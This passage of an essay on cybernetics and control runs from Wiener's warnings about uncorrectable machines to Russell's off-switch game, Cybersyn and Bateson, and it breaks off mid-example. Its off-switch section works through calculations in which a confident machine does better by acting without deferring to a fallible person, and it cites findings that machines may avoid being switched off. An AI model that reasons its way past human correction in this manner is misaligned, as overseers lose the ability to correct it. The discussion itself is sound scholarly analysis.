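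He also explained why learning made such machines more formidable. The theory of games, on which Dubarle's governing machine relied, assumes that the opponent will make the best possible reply, but successful commanders had not fought on that assumption. Nelson was bold at sea because he knew how inexperienced the continental navies were, and Napoleon exploited the rigid thinking of the Austrian general Wurmser. A machine that studies the record of past games can likewise learn which policies win against the players it actually meets, and a trick that once beat it may then stop working.

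Wiener's argument about control starts from the programmer's loss of understanding. When a machine works out its own policy, its designer and operator no longer follow many of the steps by which it reaches a decision. Wiener accepted that people might eventually be able to understand every part of a machine's behaviour, but they might need longer than the machine takes to finish its task, perhaps generations longer.

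Wiener then pointed out that human action depends on feedback. To prevent a disaster, people need both a way to change the machine's course and the information to know when to use it. He returned to the patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand up because he gets no feedback from his limbs. Wiener thought this condition could be as serious a loss as paralysis. An off switch, like the patient's muscles, may work perfectly and still be useless if the operator does not know when to press it.

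Speed makes this worse, because a driver may hit a wall before he can see it and brake. If people cannot intervene in time, the outcome depends on what they told the machine to do at the start. Wiener wrote that they had better be quite sure its purpose is the one they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

His industrial example is a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt because he finds out six months too late that he should have stopped production. If the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day and sells 8,000, it will have about 360,000 unsold bottles after six months. The factory has done exactly what its owner asked. He asked for bottles because he normally makes money by selling them, but he did not say what should happen when making more bottles no longer made him money.

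A more alarming case was a machine that decides when to launch missiles. It would have to learn from war games, because the number of real nuclear wars needed to teach it anything would probably leave nobody alive. If the rules of the game did not match what a country wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. Wiener found the same pattern in stories about magic. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident.

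### How much the argument proves

The bottle factory example does not depend on a learning machine, or even a fast one. Bottles pile up slowly and in plain sight, so the owner could have seen the problem by walking through the warehouse. A simple rule linking production to sales would have saved him. The example shows how a badly chosen purpose causes harm, but it is weak evidence that machines will act too fast for people to correct them.

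Samuel's checkers program is an imperfect example too. Wiener wrote that such programs escape "from the completely effective control" of their makers. Samuel could not foresee his program's moves and perhaps could not beat it. But the program took about 30 seconds over a move, printed its leading features at frequent intervals, and let him restore earlier settings by hand. He could also have made it try to lose by changing one sign. He had lost control of the game as any weaker player does, but he kept complete control of the program's goal.

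These objections do not refute the main argument, because it is conditional. Wiener said that people must get the purpose right *if* they use a machine whose action is too fast and irrevocable for them to interfere. Samuel's program does not meet that condition, but a machine that launches missiles might. Wiener did not emphasize that people can therefore do more than specify the purpose more carefully. They can also slow the machine down, limit what it can do before someone checks it, or decide not to build it.

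Wiener recommended, as a general precaution, that understanding of machines should develop in step with their performance. He also saw that the trouble can arise when the human is the faster partner. A scientist works within the history of science, where fifty years are like a day in one person's life, so he can see only a little of where his work is leading. Wiener called it naive to assume that the faster people use their new powers, the better.

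### Samuel's reply

Samuel published his refutation in *Science* in September 1960. In the extracts reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he wrote, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from these by rules the programmer specified. He argued that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines.

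Samuel was right that his program had no will. He had chosen its goal, and nothing in its results suggests that it wanted anything. This is a good answer to the fear that the program might turn against people, but Wiener's argument does not depend on a machine having wishes. His magic objects are dangerous because they carry out requests literally. In an unpublished 1949 newspaper article, which Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* discusses, he had made a claim that Samuel could have accepted, that machines would do what people asked of them and not what people ought to have asked.

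The claim that nothing comes out that nobody has put in is true if it means that the program, its starting settings and its opponents' moves together determine its play. But Samuel's own experiments refute the claim if it means that he knew what the program would do. At least 20 different features held the largest weight at some time during the first 28 games, and two of them returned to the top of the list with their signs reversed. Samuel understood the procedure that produced these weights, but he did not set them himself or foresee the games they came from.

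Samuel's point about subsidiary intentions supports Wiener's argument. A program can derive a harmful aim from a harmless one by following its rules correctly. Samuel had realised, for example, that a program designed to make its scores agree might count the squares on the board. He caught the problem in advance because he understood both checkers and the scoring formula. Wiener worried about machines whose makers would not understand enough to do this.

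Samuel's choice between magic and a human will that is mechanical would not have troubled Wiener much either, because he and Rosenblueth had already held that human beings, as objects of scientific enquiry, do not differ from machines.

Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In 1981 the mathematician P. R. Masani sent him "The Future of Automatic Machinery", a paper Wiener had written in the early 1950s. In his draft comments, Samuel (1981) praised it as level-headed and said that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He thought these fears had proved largely unjustified and complained that people who shared them were blaming the computer for human failings.

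The early paper came close to Samuel's position. In it, Wiener had written that machines were dangerous because they embodied "our own stupidities and shortcomings", not because they had an independent will. Samuel thought this was still true. But he also noted that Wiener had been calm in 1952 because he expected computers to remain far simpler than the brain, and that they had since outgrown many of the limits Wiener described. This concession is awkward because it removes the reason for Wiener's calm and makes his change of mind look less like an obsession. Both men thought people gave machines their purpose, but they disagreed about how reassuring that was.

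### The intelligent slave

In the same article, Wiener compared a machine's owner to a slave's owner, who wants the slave to be both obedient and intelligent enough to help him. But Wiener wrote, "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He imagined that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. He thought that as machines worked at a higher level, the rule of machines that Butler had foretold came nearer.

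Wiener introduced this as a moral problem. He granted that slavery is bad because it is cruel, but put the cruelty aside and argued that slavery also contradicts itself. His argument for this is a practical one about why owners do not get what they want. A Roman who saw nothing wrong with slavery could have accepted all of it and decided to buy less intelligent slaves.

A clever slave may disobey because he has wishes of his own and the ability to pursue them. Samuel's program had neither, and it could become much better at checkers without becoming less obedient. But a slave can also come to dominate his master without meaning to. Suppose a landowner asks his steward every week how much grain to sell and has no way of checking the answer. After a few years the steward will be running the estate, however loyal he is, because his master never has grounds to overrule him. This requires no rebellious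 wishes, so it could happen just as easily with a machine whose advice its owner cannot judge.

Wiener's word "complete" matters too. Suppose the landowner orders the steward to sell all the grain today, and the steward knows that the price will double tomorrow. He can obey and waste his intelligence, or disobey by waiting. He can avoid this choice by telling the landowner what he knows and letting him decide, if there is time to reach him before the market closes.

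Whether it is wrong to want complete obedience from a machine is a separate question. Wiener called machines mechanical slaves and saw no cruelty in owning them. In 2022 the philosopher Sven Nyholm challenged the common assumption that having control over AI is good and losing it is bad, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026). Control can be direct or indirect, robust or fragile, and its value depends on who is being controlled. Self-control is usually good, but control over other people, as in slavery, is not, so some forms of control over AI may also be bad.

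Nyholm was thinking particularly of robots that resemble humans, where wanting total control may express something objectionable even if the robot feels nothing. His argument has little force against Samuel, who had no one to wrong when he reversed a sign in a scoring formula. It would have much more force if a machine had interests of its own. Measuring a machine's performance can't settle whether it does, since playing checkers better doesn't make it more capable of suffering.

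Vacek replied in 2023, as Chin and colleagues put it, that people should want limited yet considerable control over AI. This is a sensible answer to anyone who thinks control must be either total or absent. A parent who holds a small child's hand at a busy road controls the child without treating her as a slave. But the reply leaves open which limits matter. We expect parents to give up control as a child grows up, whereas a machine's owner has a practical reason to want more control as the machine becomes more capable. If machines ever did have interests, making them more docile might solve Wiener's practical problem but worsen the moral one.

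### A machine that is unsure what people want

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell took up Wiener's warning about purposes. He agreed that people are unlikely to specify exactly what they want, and proposed that they stop giving machines a fixed purpose. He argued that a machine should aim only to satisfy people's preferences, start out uncertain what these are, and learn about them from what people do.

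Russell thought this would also give a machine a reason to let people switch it off. If a machine is certain of its goal, being switched off can only stop it from reaching that goal. An uncertain machine can treat a person's decision to switch it off as evidence that it was about to do something the person did not want. Russell had worked out the idea with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel in a 2017 paper, "The Off-Switch Game".

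A small example shows how the reasoning works. Suppose a machine is considering an act that has a 0.6 probability of being worth +1 to a person and a 0.4 probability of being worth −1. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine goes ahead, the expected value is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2

If it first refers the decision to a person who knows which case it is, the person will allow the act when it is good and stop it when it is bad:

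0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

The machine therefore does better by asking, even though it wants nothing except the person's benefit and thinks that the act is probably good.

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whichever case it is. A good act goes ahead with probability 1 − *e*, and a bad one with probability *e*:

0.6 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × *e* = 0.6 − *e*

Asking is still better if the person errs one time in ten, because it yields 0.5. Once *e* exceeds 0.4, asking yields less than 0.2, and the machine does better by acting. In general, if the machine assigns probability *p* to the act being good, asking is worth *p* − *e* and acting is worth 2*p* − 1. The machine should act without asking whenever *e* is greater than 1 − *p*, its own chance of being wrong.

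| Probability that the act is good | Value of acting | Value of asking a person who errs 5% of the time | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1% |

Wiener's contradiction appears again in the last row. Russell's machine obeys people because it is uncertain what they want, so it has less reason to obey as it learns more. For example, a machine that is right 99% of the time does better if it doesn't obey a person who is right 95% of the time.

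Wiener's point about speed also applies, because asking takes time. If the person errs one time in ten and the act has a 0.6 chance of being good, asking is better by 0.3. If the delay loses more than that, the machine should go ahead without asking. The landowner's steward faces the same calculation when the market is about to close and his master is a day's ride away.

Later work has answered some of the questions that the 2017 paper left open, mostly with discouraging results. In a 2018 paper, "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework", Ryan Carey showed that a programmer's mistake can remove the machine's incentive to obey. If the machine's list of things people might want leaves out what they really want, it can become confident of the wrong answer and calculate no benefit from being corrected. Wiener's problem then returns at an earlier stage, because people who no longer have to state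 the right purpose must still make sure that it is on the machine's list.

In "The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game" (2024), Andrew Garber and colleagues dropped the assumption that the person can see everything relevant. They found that a machine may do best to avoid being switched off even when the person is perfectly rational and the two want the same thing, because the person may lack information that the machine has. Letting them communicate can improve the result they can expect and never worsens it. But if they can exchange only a limited amount of information, communication can make the machine defer to the person less often.

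These results are about what produces the best outcome for the person, and they treat her decisions as more or less reliable evidence of what that outcome is. People usually expect more than this from the power to correct. A patient has the right to refuse an operation even if her surgeon's judgment is more reliable than hers, and the calculation provides no basis for that right.

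## Beer's factory and Chile's Cybersyn: control as self-regulation

Wiener worried that people might not understand a fast machine in time to correct it. Stafford Beer thought managers always faced this problem, because nobody can fully know an exceedingly complex system such as a firm or an economy. He concluded that managers could control such a system only by helping it regulate itself. He worked on this idea first in a steel mill and then, from 1971 to 1973, in the nationalised industries of Chile, where critics accused him of building a tool for central control.

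Beer was working in the steel industry in 1950 when a friend gave him a copy of Wiener's *Cybernetics*. According to Medina's *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006), Beer wrote Wiener an enthusiastic letter and was invited to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He later directed cybernetics and operations research at United Steel, Britain's largest steel company. Operations research uses mathematical models to improve how organisations work.

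Beer complained that firms were buying computers only to replace their paper records. In a passage that Pickering quotes, he compared most firms to someone driving flat out down a motorway with his eyes on the rear-view mirror. This is a little unfair, because a firm has to infer the future from the past. But a firm that learns its sales six months late has the same trouble as a helmsman with an old compass reading, and Beer could at least provide more recent figures.

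### A factory that needed a brain

In the 1950s engineers looked forward to the automatic factory, which computers would run without people. Beer compared it to a dog whose spinal cord has been cut below the brain. The dog keeps its reflexes but cannot learn, and an automatic factory could likewise keep smoothly making something nobody wanted any more. Beer thought the factory needed a brain, something like Ashby's homeostat, to adapt it to its surroundings.

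Beer's design had three parts. One would collect figures about the factory and its market and reduce them to a few meaningful quantities. Another would turn decisions into orders for buying, producing and selling. A balancing unit between them, which he called the U-machine, would look for an equilibrium between the inside of the firm and the outside world.

By 1960 Beer had a partial version at Templeborough Rolling Mills, which belonged to United Steel. Every day the staff gathered figures such as the tons of material bought, its cost and the cash at the bank, and reduced them to twelve variables, six describing the mill and six its economic surroundings. Clerks did this by hand, following rules that operations researchers had written, though Beer could see how to automate it. Nobody knew how to build the balancing unit, so the mill's managers used the twelve variables to make its decisions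 themselves.

Beer used twelve numbers to describe the mill, an unknowable system. He did not claim that they captured everything about it, and he expected to revise how they classified events as he gained experience. Even if each number could only be low, normal or high, there would be 3¹², or 531,441, combinations. Beer concluded from Ashby's law of requisite variety that the balancing unit would need a very large number of possible responses, and he did not want to design them one by one.

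### Water fleas and iron filings

Beer therefore looked for something in nature that already adapted to its surroundings. He reported in 1962 that he had used feedback to train young children to solve simultaneous equations without teaching them the mathematics, and he discussed trying the same with mice. He tried to get *Daphnia*, tiny water fleas from a local pond, to swallow iron filings so that he could influence them with magnets. He also tried *Euglena*, a single-celled organism, using light as the signal. His last attempt used a whole pond in a tank, including a leech.

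The Santiago Boys' *Andy Pickering*, a 2022 interview with the historian, explains what went wrong. The water fleas excreted the iron, which fouled the water. Beer also needed to translate the factory's condition into something the pond would respond to, but he never found a way. He ran a steelworks during the day and did these experiments in his spare time.

The failure was partly practical, but it also points to a difficulty with the idea. A pond that adapts keeps itself going whether or not a mill sells its steel. To make the pond work for the mill, Beer would have had to ensure that a fall in orders upset the pond and that only a useful decision let it settle again. Ashby had trained his homeostat in much the same way. Pickering admires the experiments for enlisting living things instead of bending them to human will, but the pond would have regulated itself for a purpose Beer had chosen.

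### The viable system model

In the early 1960s Beer gave up trying to replace the managers and decided to arrange the flow of information around them instead. His 1972 book, *Brain of the Firm*, modelled organisations on the human nervous system. Its viable system model has five levels, all of which Beer believed an organisation needs to survive in changing surroundings. The table combines Pickering's list of body parts with Medina's example of a nationalised Chilean firm.

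| Level | In the body | In the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limbs and organs | The plants, which mostly run themselves |
| 2 | Sympathetic nervous system | Links that carry figures between plants and upward, and damp conflicts |
| 3 | Pons and medulla, in the brainstem | The director of operations, who keeps the plants working together |
| 4 | Base of the brain | A development office, which studies the outside world and plans ahead |
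| 5 | Cortex | The head of the firm, who sets its direction and level of production |

Most Chilean state firms had nothing like the fourth level, so Beer would have had to create it. He also held that the pattern repeats at every scale. Each plant has five levels of its own, and the firm is one of the parts at the bottom of a larger system, such as the national economy.

Most of the time the plants make their own decisions, and the managers above them hear only about problems the plants cannot solve. Suppose two plants draw coal from the same yard and there is not enough for both. They may agree to run on different days. If they can't, the director of operations divides the coal, and one plant may have to close for a week although it has done nothing wrong. Beer accepted this. He wrote that a firm must sometimes sacrifice the needs of one division to those of others, and he thought only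 the top level could resolve such conflicts. But he wanted information and objections to travel in both directions, and he wanted each level to be able to reject what another proposed.

### How much freedom is possible

Beer claimed that his model gave the parts of an organisation as much freedom as they could have without the organisation breaking up. Pickering told The Santiago Boys that Beer ruled out total freedom "in an anarchist sense" because Ashby had calculated how long many freely interacting parts could take to settle into any order.

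The wait is hopelessly long only if all the parts have to settle at once. The calculations therefore give a good reason to divide a large group into parts that do not all depend on one another, but they do not show that someone has to be in charge of those parts.

An anarchist could therefore take much from Beer, particularly the self-governing plants and the idea that order doesn't require constant commands, while rejecting the fifth level. There is little sign that anarchism influenced Beer. When Amelia Davenport asked Pickering about parallels with Peter Kropotkin's evolutionary anarchism, he said it was hard to find any trace of Kropotkin in cybernetics.

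Beer later devised syntegration, a discussion procedure with no top level. It usually places participants on the edges of an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, 30 edges and 12 corners. Each corner stands for a topic, and each of the thirty participants joins the discussions at both ends of his or her edge. Every discussion therefore has five members, and an idea can pass from group to group and return in a different form to the people who proposed it. Beer called this "perfect democracy". The procedure stops a chairman from rigging the agenda, but someone still has to choose the thirty participants, and a country would need a way to hear everyone else.

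### An economy on one computer

Salvador Allende, a socialist who won Chile's presidential election in 1970, wanted to bring the main industries under state control by legal means. By the end of 1971 his government had taken over all the major mining companies and 68 other firms. It appointed managers called interventors to run them, and shared these posts among the parties in its coalition, Popular Unity. Some interventors knew nothing about the work, and in some factories workers refused to obey a manager from another party. Workers had also seized factories on their own initiative. Fewer than a quarter of the firms the government expropriated in its first year had been on its list of firms to take over.

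Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer, held the third-highest post at CORFO, the state development agency responsible for these firms. He had come across Beer's ideas as a student, while working for Beer's consulting company. In July 1971 he wrote to Beer for advice, and Beer offered to come to Chile himself.

That November Beer explained the five levels to Allende, who had trained as a pathologist and easily followed the comparison with the body. Allende insisted that the system be "decentralising, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic". Beer had reserved the fifth level for the president. When he reached it, Allende leaned back and said, "At last, *el pueblo*" (the people). Beer, who is the source of the story, loved it, but it is less reassuring than he thought, because a president who believes that his position already belongs to the people may see no need to ask them what they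 want.

Medina reports in *Project Cybersyn* that the national computer centre owned four mainframes but could offer time on only one. The state telecommunications company, however, had 400 telex machines that had been in storage since the 1960s, and the team used them to connect factories to the computer in Santiago. Telex machines send typed messages over telephone lines and other links. The team called the project Cybersyn, from "cybernetics" and "synergy", and planned four components: the telex network, a set of statistical programs called Cyberstride, a simulator of the economy, and an operations room.

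### When an alert passed upward

Engineers visited the plants and charted how each one worked. For each plant, they picked about five quantities to follow, such as the raw materials or energy it used, and chose a normal range for each quantity. One measure was the proportion of workers absent, which the team treated as a sign of "social unease". Beer wrote of control in real time in his early reports, but a firm could send its figures only once a day.

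Cyberstride discarded figures within the normal range. When a figure changed significantly, the program estimated whether the change was a temporary anomaly, a lasting jump or the start of a trend. This let it warn of problems before they became serious.

Under Beer's rule, an alert went at first only to the interventor of the firm concerned, who had a fixed time to deal with it as he saw fit. If the figure had not recovered by then, the alert passed to the committee for that sector, such as textiles, and then to CORFO's general management. A very difficult problem would reach senior officials in the operations room. Beer called the choice of recovery times "designing freedom", a phrase he also used as the title of a 1974 book.

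Much depends on that choice. Suppose, for example, that a hundred firms each have one alert in a month. Sixty solve the problem within two days, ninety within a week, and ninety-eight within thirty days.

| Recovery time allowed | Alerts that reach the sector committee | Time a serious fault may go unreported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | None |
| 2 days | 40 | 2 days |
| 7 days | 10 | 7 days |
| 30 days | 2 | 30 days |

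If firms have a week to recover, they can fix most problems before the committee hears of them. Cutting only that number to zero would show the committee every problem immediately, and turn the same telex machines and programs into a tool for supervising every factory from the capital. In Chile, engineers from CORFO and the State Technological Institute chose the recovery times, so they decided how long firms could handle problems on their own.

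For problems that reached the top, the designers built a room with seven chairs in a ring, surrounded by screens. They modelled it on a British war room of the Second World War. It had large buttons instead of keyboards, so that people who couldn't type could call up information. Beer said this would make the room suitable for workers' committees and would eliminate "the girl between themselves and the machinery", meaning the typist. Medina points out that the designers evidently expected men to sit in the chairs, and that when they spoke of workers they did not mean the women in the office.

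### The strike of October 1972

In October 1972 thousands of truck owners went on strike against the government's plans for a state trucking company. Shopkeepers, bank clerks and professional associations joined them, and the country faced shortages of essential goods. Flores set up an emergency centre at CORFO, where about 20 telex machines ran at once. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day.

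The government learned from the messages which roads were blocked and where it most needed to send fuel and raw materials. Gustavo Silva, an energy official at CORFO, credited the network with coordinating 200 loyal trucks to counter the effects of a strike by 40,000 drivers. The government survived, although it had to bring three senior military officers into the cabinet.

The network's use during the truck owners' strike was the project's greatest success, and it owed very little to the viable system model. People in one town typed what they needed, and people in Santiago typed back. Cyberstride did not have to filter the messages, and the interventors' recovery times played no part. The network also helped the government do without the truck owners. This was not self-regulation, because the truck owners were as much a part of the Chilean economy as the factories were, though many people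 would think that a government facing such a strike was entitled to do it.

Flores became minister of the economy and came to believe that no computer system could deal with inflation, a black market and the threat of a coup. Beer drew the opposite conclusion and wanted to extend cybernetics to distribution, consumption and eventually the whole process of government. Colleagues who thought he was a genius told him that his plans were politically unrealistic.

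### What was working in September 1973

On 11 September 1973 the armed forces overthrew the government, and Allende died that day. By then the components of Cybersyn were at very different stages of development.

| Component | State at the time of the coup |
|---|---|
| Telex network | In regular government use |
| Cyberstride | First printout in March 1972; processed the figures that firms sent in |
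| Economic simulator | Still experimental |
| Operations room | Prototype finished in December 1972, but never operational |

In May 1973 Allende told Congress that the system included 26.7% of the nationalised industries, more than a hundred of them, which produced half of the sector's revenue. Medina adds that this means they were included "to some degree". *Stafford Beer*, a tribute to his life, puts the share at 75% by the time of the coup. The network may have grown over the summer, but it is hard to believe that it nearly tripled in four months while the economy was falling apart. The 75% may measure something other than the number of firms. The tribute also says the information was no more than a day old, but the daily report that CORFO delivered to the presidential palace used figures from several days earlier.

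Even so, a few days was a great improvement on the six months the government had previously waited for economic statistics. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina, 2011), a full history of the project, describes it as never completely implemented. Pickering went further and told Davenport that in practice Cybersyn "hardly got started".

Chile's economy bore out Beer's theory that an economy can always surprise the people who try to manage it. His team tracked materials and finished goods, while the country's worst troubles came from inflation, hoarding, strikes and American pressure. Recognising that the economy was unknowable had not ensured that the team measured the right things. Beer later admitted that the model could not adequately represent changes in economic management that had nothing to do with who legally owned the factories.

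### Big Brother or the people's tools

The Chilean press learned of the project at the beginning of 1973. The newsmagazine *Ercilla* titled its article "Mr. Beer's 'Big Brother'", and the right-wing *Qué Pasa* announced that Popular Unity was controlling the country by computer. In Britain, *New Scientist* and *Science for People* called the system too centralised and an abuse of the Chilean population. Dubarle had raised the fear of a governing machine in 1948, and critics now applied it to an actual computer. The American computer expert Herb Grosch called the concept "beastly", but he also refused to believe that Beer's team could have built it in a few months, which, if correct, would have left the other critics little reason to fear it.

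Beer replied that the design did the opposite of what his critics said. Plants managed their own affairs, the interventor heard of a problem before anyone above him did, and the software discarded most of the information a prying government would want to keep. In a February 1973 lecture, he said he was making "the maximum effort towards the devolution of power", and he called his inventions the people's tools.

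Beer also wanted ordinary citizens to be able to correct the government. In March 1972 he proposed putting meters in a representative sample of homes so that people watching a political speech on television could signal their pleasure or displeasure. Pickering describes a version in which a giant dial beside the politician would show the combined result, and viewers would know that the politician could see it too. The public display is the best part of the idea, because a politician cannot quietly ignore a result that the whole country has seen. But the dial would not oblige him to act, and viewers could not use it to explain what was wrong or suggest a different policy.

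The critics could have quoted Allende, who had said that he would always favour a centralised economy and that companies would have to conform to the government's planning. He also believed in workers' participation and civil liberties, and his government never fully settled how to reconcile these with central planning. Beer's model has the same tension, because it leaves the plants alone only until the top level decides that the whole system is in danger.

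### Who saw the figures

In practice, the officials at the centre saw Cybersyn's results and the factory managers did not. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office received the firms' figures every afternoon, ran them through the computer and sent the results to CORFO without notifying the interventors. The strongest point in Beer's favour was the rule that an alert went to the firm first. But how people used the system is better evidence than what he intended, and they used it in a way much closer to what *New Scientist* feared than to what he described.

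Cybersyn was unfinished, and the government could barely keep the shops supplied, so officials had little time to meddle in a textile mill. But the system could already send information to Santiago, while the protection for firms' freedom was among the parts that did not work yet. Any such system built in stages runs the same risk, because collecting figures is easier than persuading officials not to act on them.

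Workers had even less to do with Cybersyn than managers. The engineers had instructions to build their factory models with workers' committees, but they often talked down to the workers or ignored them and dealt with the management. To avoid labour disputes, they presented the project as purely technical. The team prepared training courses, but the coup came before these had any effect, and most workers never knew the system existed.

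At least one factory, the electrical appliance maker MADEMSA, was an exception. Its interventor found that employees liked seeing production figures and used them to work out bonuses for collective output. When he left, the factory dropped the project. Private factory owners also asked to join, because they wanted a free telex.

Beer argued that nobody was better qualified to model a plant than someone who spent his life working in it, and he wrote to Allende urging that workers learn to make the models themselves. Others on the team had different priorities. One later wrote that workers should have channels for feedback at every level of the system, but should also learn to accept expert advice. Tomás Kohn, who modelled the textile factories, told Beer in April 1973 that he hadn't seen a single manager who was really motivated by the central idea. Managers accepted the work as long as it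 gave them better tools for traditional management.

Medina concludes that the project tended to entrench the practices that had kept workers powerless before Allende. The evidence supports her, though Cybersyn lasted less than two years and spent half of that time in an economic emergency. A longer trial might have gone better, but it might also have made the centre more used to seeing everything.

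### The same system under another government

Beer thought of cybernetics as a neutral science that could make a capitalist richer or a dictator stronger. In 1973, the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build similar systems. According to Beer, members of Chile's opposition parties wrote to congratulate him on the design, leaving out the participation of workers.

That April Beer set out his fears in a report called "On Decybernation". It has never appeared in print, according to *On Decybernation* (2023), a blog post by someone who went to read it in Beer's archive in Liverpool. Beer warned that if people took the invention apart and used only the pieces they liked, the result would be "an old system of government with some new tools", and the tools could become instruments of oppression.

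This was honest, but it weakens Beer's reply to the critics. He had told them that the design protected freedom, and now he was saying that it did so only if everyone accepted all of it. His own colleagues were already using only parts of it. The safeguard was weak because officials could remove it by losing interest in it. The firms had no legal right to their recovery time, and the workers had no vote on what the system measured.

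Pickering writes that after the coup, some factions in Chile hoped to run Cybersyn as a simple chain of command. The military tried several times to understand the system, failed, and dismantled the operations room. Some members of the team fled the country, and others went to prison. The military's failure does little to show that the design resisted misuse, because the soldiers could rule by force without the system's statistics.

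They would not have had to change much. Cyberstride already included a daily measure of absent workers, and a sudden rise at one factory could mean influenza, a broken bus or the start of a strike. Under Beer's rule, the manager would have had time to find out which it was before anyone in Santiago heard about it. With the recovery time set to zero, an officer could have read the same figure that afternoon and sent soldiers.

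## Bateson on alcoholism and DDT: why no part controls the whole

Beer wanted the parts of an organisation to run themselves, but his fifth level could still overrule them. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson doubted that any level could rule in that way. In *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972), he argued that no part of a feedback circuit has one-sided control over the rest. He used "lineal control" to mean trying to act on a web of feedback loops as if cause and effect ran in a straight line. Two of his main examples were an alcoholic trying to stay sober and the insecticide DDT.

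### The drinker and the bottle

From 1949 to 1952 Bateson worked with a few alcoholic patients at a veterans' hospital in Palo Alto, California. Most also had a diagnosis of schizophrenia, and he feared he had not helped them at all. His 1971 essay "The Cybernetics of 'Self'" draws mainly on the publications of Alcoholics Anonymous (AA), an organisation in which alcoholics help one another stop drinking.

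Bateson began by reasoning that if something about the way a man lives when sober drives him to drink, then strengthening that way of living will not cure him. But the man's friends try to strengthen it when they tell him to be strong and resist temptation. He usually agrees with them, and sees himself as a captain whose will ought to command the rest of him.

To explain why this fails, Bateson distinguished two kinds of relationship. In a symmetrical relationship, each side answers the other with more of the same behaviour, as in an arms race. In a complementary relationship, the two sides behave differently but fit together, as when one person looks after another. Either kind can escalate. In an arms race, a country tries harder when its rival looks strong and relaxes when its rival looks weak. Bateson thought the drinker treats the bottle as such a rival.

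The contest starts when people blame the alcoholic for drinking and he sets out to prove that he can stay sober. His pride rests on "I can", not on anything he has achieved, so he needs a challenge. After he has been sober for a while, staying sober no longer proves much, but taking one drink and then stopping would. He takes the drink, loses all motivation to stop, and goes on a binge. People then have more reason to blame him, so he has more to prove.

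Other people are part of the loop too. Early on, the man matches his friends drink for drink. Later his wife tries to take charge of him or protect him, and he resents both because they put him in a dependent position. Eventually he may drink alone, trying to prove that alcohol can't kill him.

Getting drunk ends the contest for a few hours. The drinker stops comparing himself with others and feels part of the company again. Bateson concluded that the drunk man is partly right that he belongs to a system larger than his conscious will, which the sober man gets wrong. Bateson admitted that direct evidence was scarce and relied on songs, stories and the custom of sharing wine.

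### Why admitting defeat helps

AA's first step asks the alcoholic to admit that he is powerless over alcohol and that his life has become unmanageable. The second asks him to believe that a power greater than himself could restore him to sanity. Bateson called the first step a change to a more correct theory of the self, though many people regard it as a surrender.

The drinker's will belongs to the same person as his alcoholism, so it can't stand apart from his habits and give them orders, as the false theory supposes. It also grows weaker whenever he seems to be winning. An AA leaflet compares using willpower to lifting yourself by your bootstraps. When the drinker admits that he can't win, he gives up the challenge that kept sending him back to drinking. The AA slogan "Once an alcoholic, always an alcoholic" helps in the same way, because a man who thinks he is cured may take a drink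 to test the cure.

Few drinkers accept this because of an argument. AA suggests that anyone in doubt go to the nearest bar, start drinking and try to stop abruptly, more than once. Bateson compared this test to telling a driver to brake suddenly on a slippery road. The drinker finds out when he loses control, whereas Wiener's driver tested the grip of an icy road with small turns of the wheel. AA calls the crisis in which a drinker finally sees that he has lost control "hitting bottom".

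Bateson's account explains why a man might relapse just when he is doing well, which is hard to explain if his only problem is a lack of willpower. But it is weak evidence that AA's method works. Bateson credited AA with the only outstanding record of success, but he gave no figures and did not compare its members with other drinkers. He also noted that AA tends to explain a relapse by saying that the member had not yet hit bottom. If nobody can recognise the bottom until someone has recovered from it, this explanation will fit any result. Bateson did not claim that his theory covered all alcoholics, or that AA's way of life was the only right one.

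The first step does not make the member helpless. He still has to go to meetings and turn down drinks, and AA's prayer asks for the courage to change what one can as well as the serenity to accept what one can't. "Powerless" makes most sense as a claim about one method, trying to beat alcohol in a trial of strength. A helmsman who accepts that his ship can't sail straight into the wind can still reach an upwind port by zigzagging.

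### An arc of a circuit

In "Conscious Purpose versus Nature", a 1967 lecture, Bateson applied the same idea to whole societies. He argued that people mostly notice what bears on their purposes. Someone who wants D discovers that B leads to C and C leads to D, and therefore does B. Each link may be correct, but Bateson said that such a person sees only an arc of a circuit, because in a forest or a society D usually has effects of its own, and some of these come back to affect the person who did B.

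Bateson gave Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, as an example. People still wanted to drink, so bootleggers appeared to supply them, and the police system changed to control the bootleggers. When politicians began to discuss lifting the ban, the bootleggers, and possibly the police, had reason to want it kept.

Bateson's fullest example is DDT, which he discussed in "The Roots of Ecological Crisis", his testimony to a committee of Hawaii's State Senate in March 1970. The discovery in 1939 that DDT kills insects won a Nobel Prize. People used it to increase harvests and to protect soldiers and others from malaria. But DDT also killed the animals that ate the insects, and the insects themselves became resistant. Industry had invested heavily in making it, and the human population it helped feed and protect kept growing. Scientists knew by 1950 that it was seriously toxic to many other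 animals, yet Bateson said people were only beginning to control it in 1970. He called this an addiction, because the world had come to depend on a quick remedy that was now doing harm.

A made-up example shows how the damage can return. Suppose the insects in a field would triple every year, from 1,000 to 3,000, but birds eat 2,000 of them. A farmer sprays the field once, which kills 90% of the insects, and all the birds die from eating poisoned ones.

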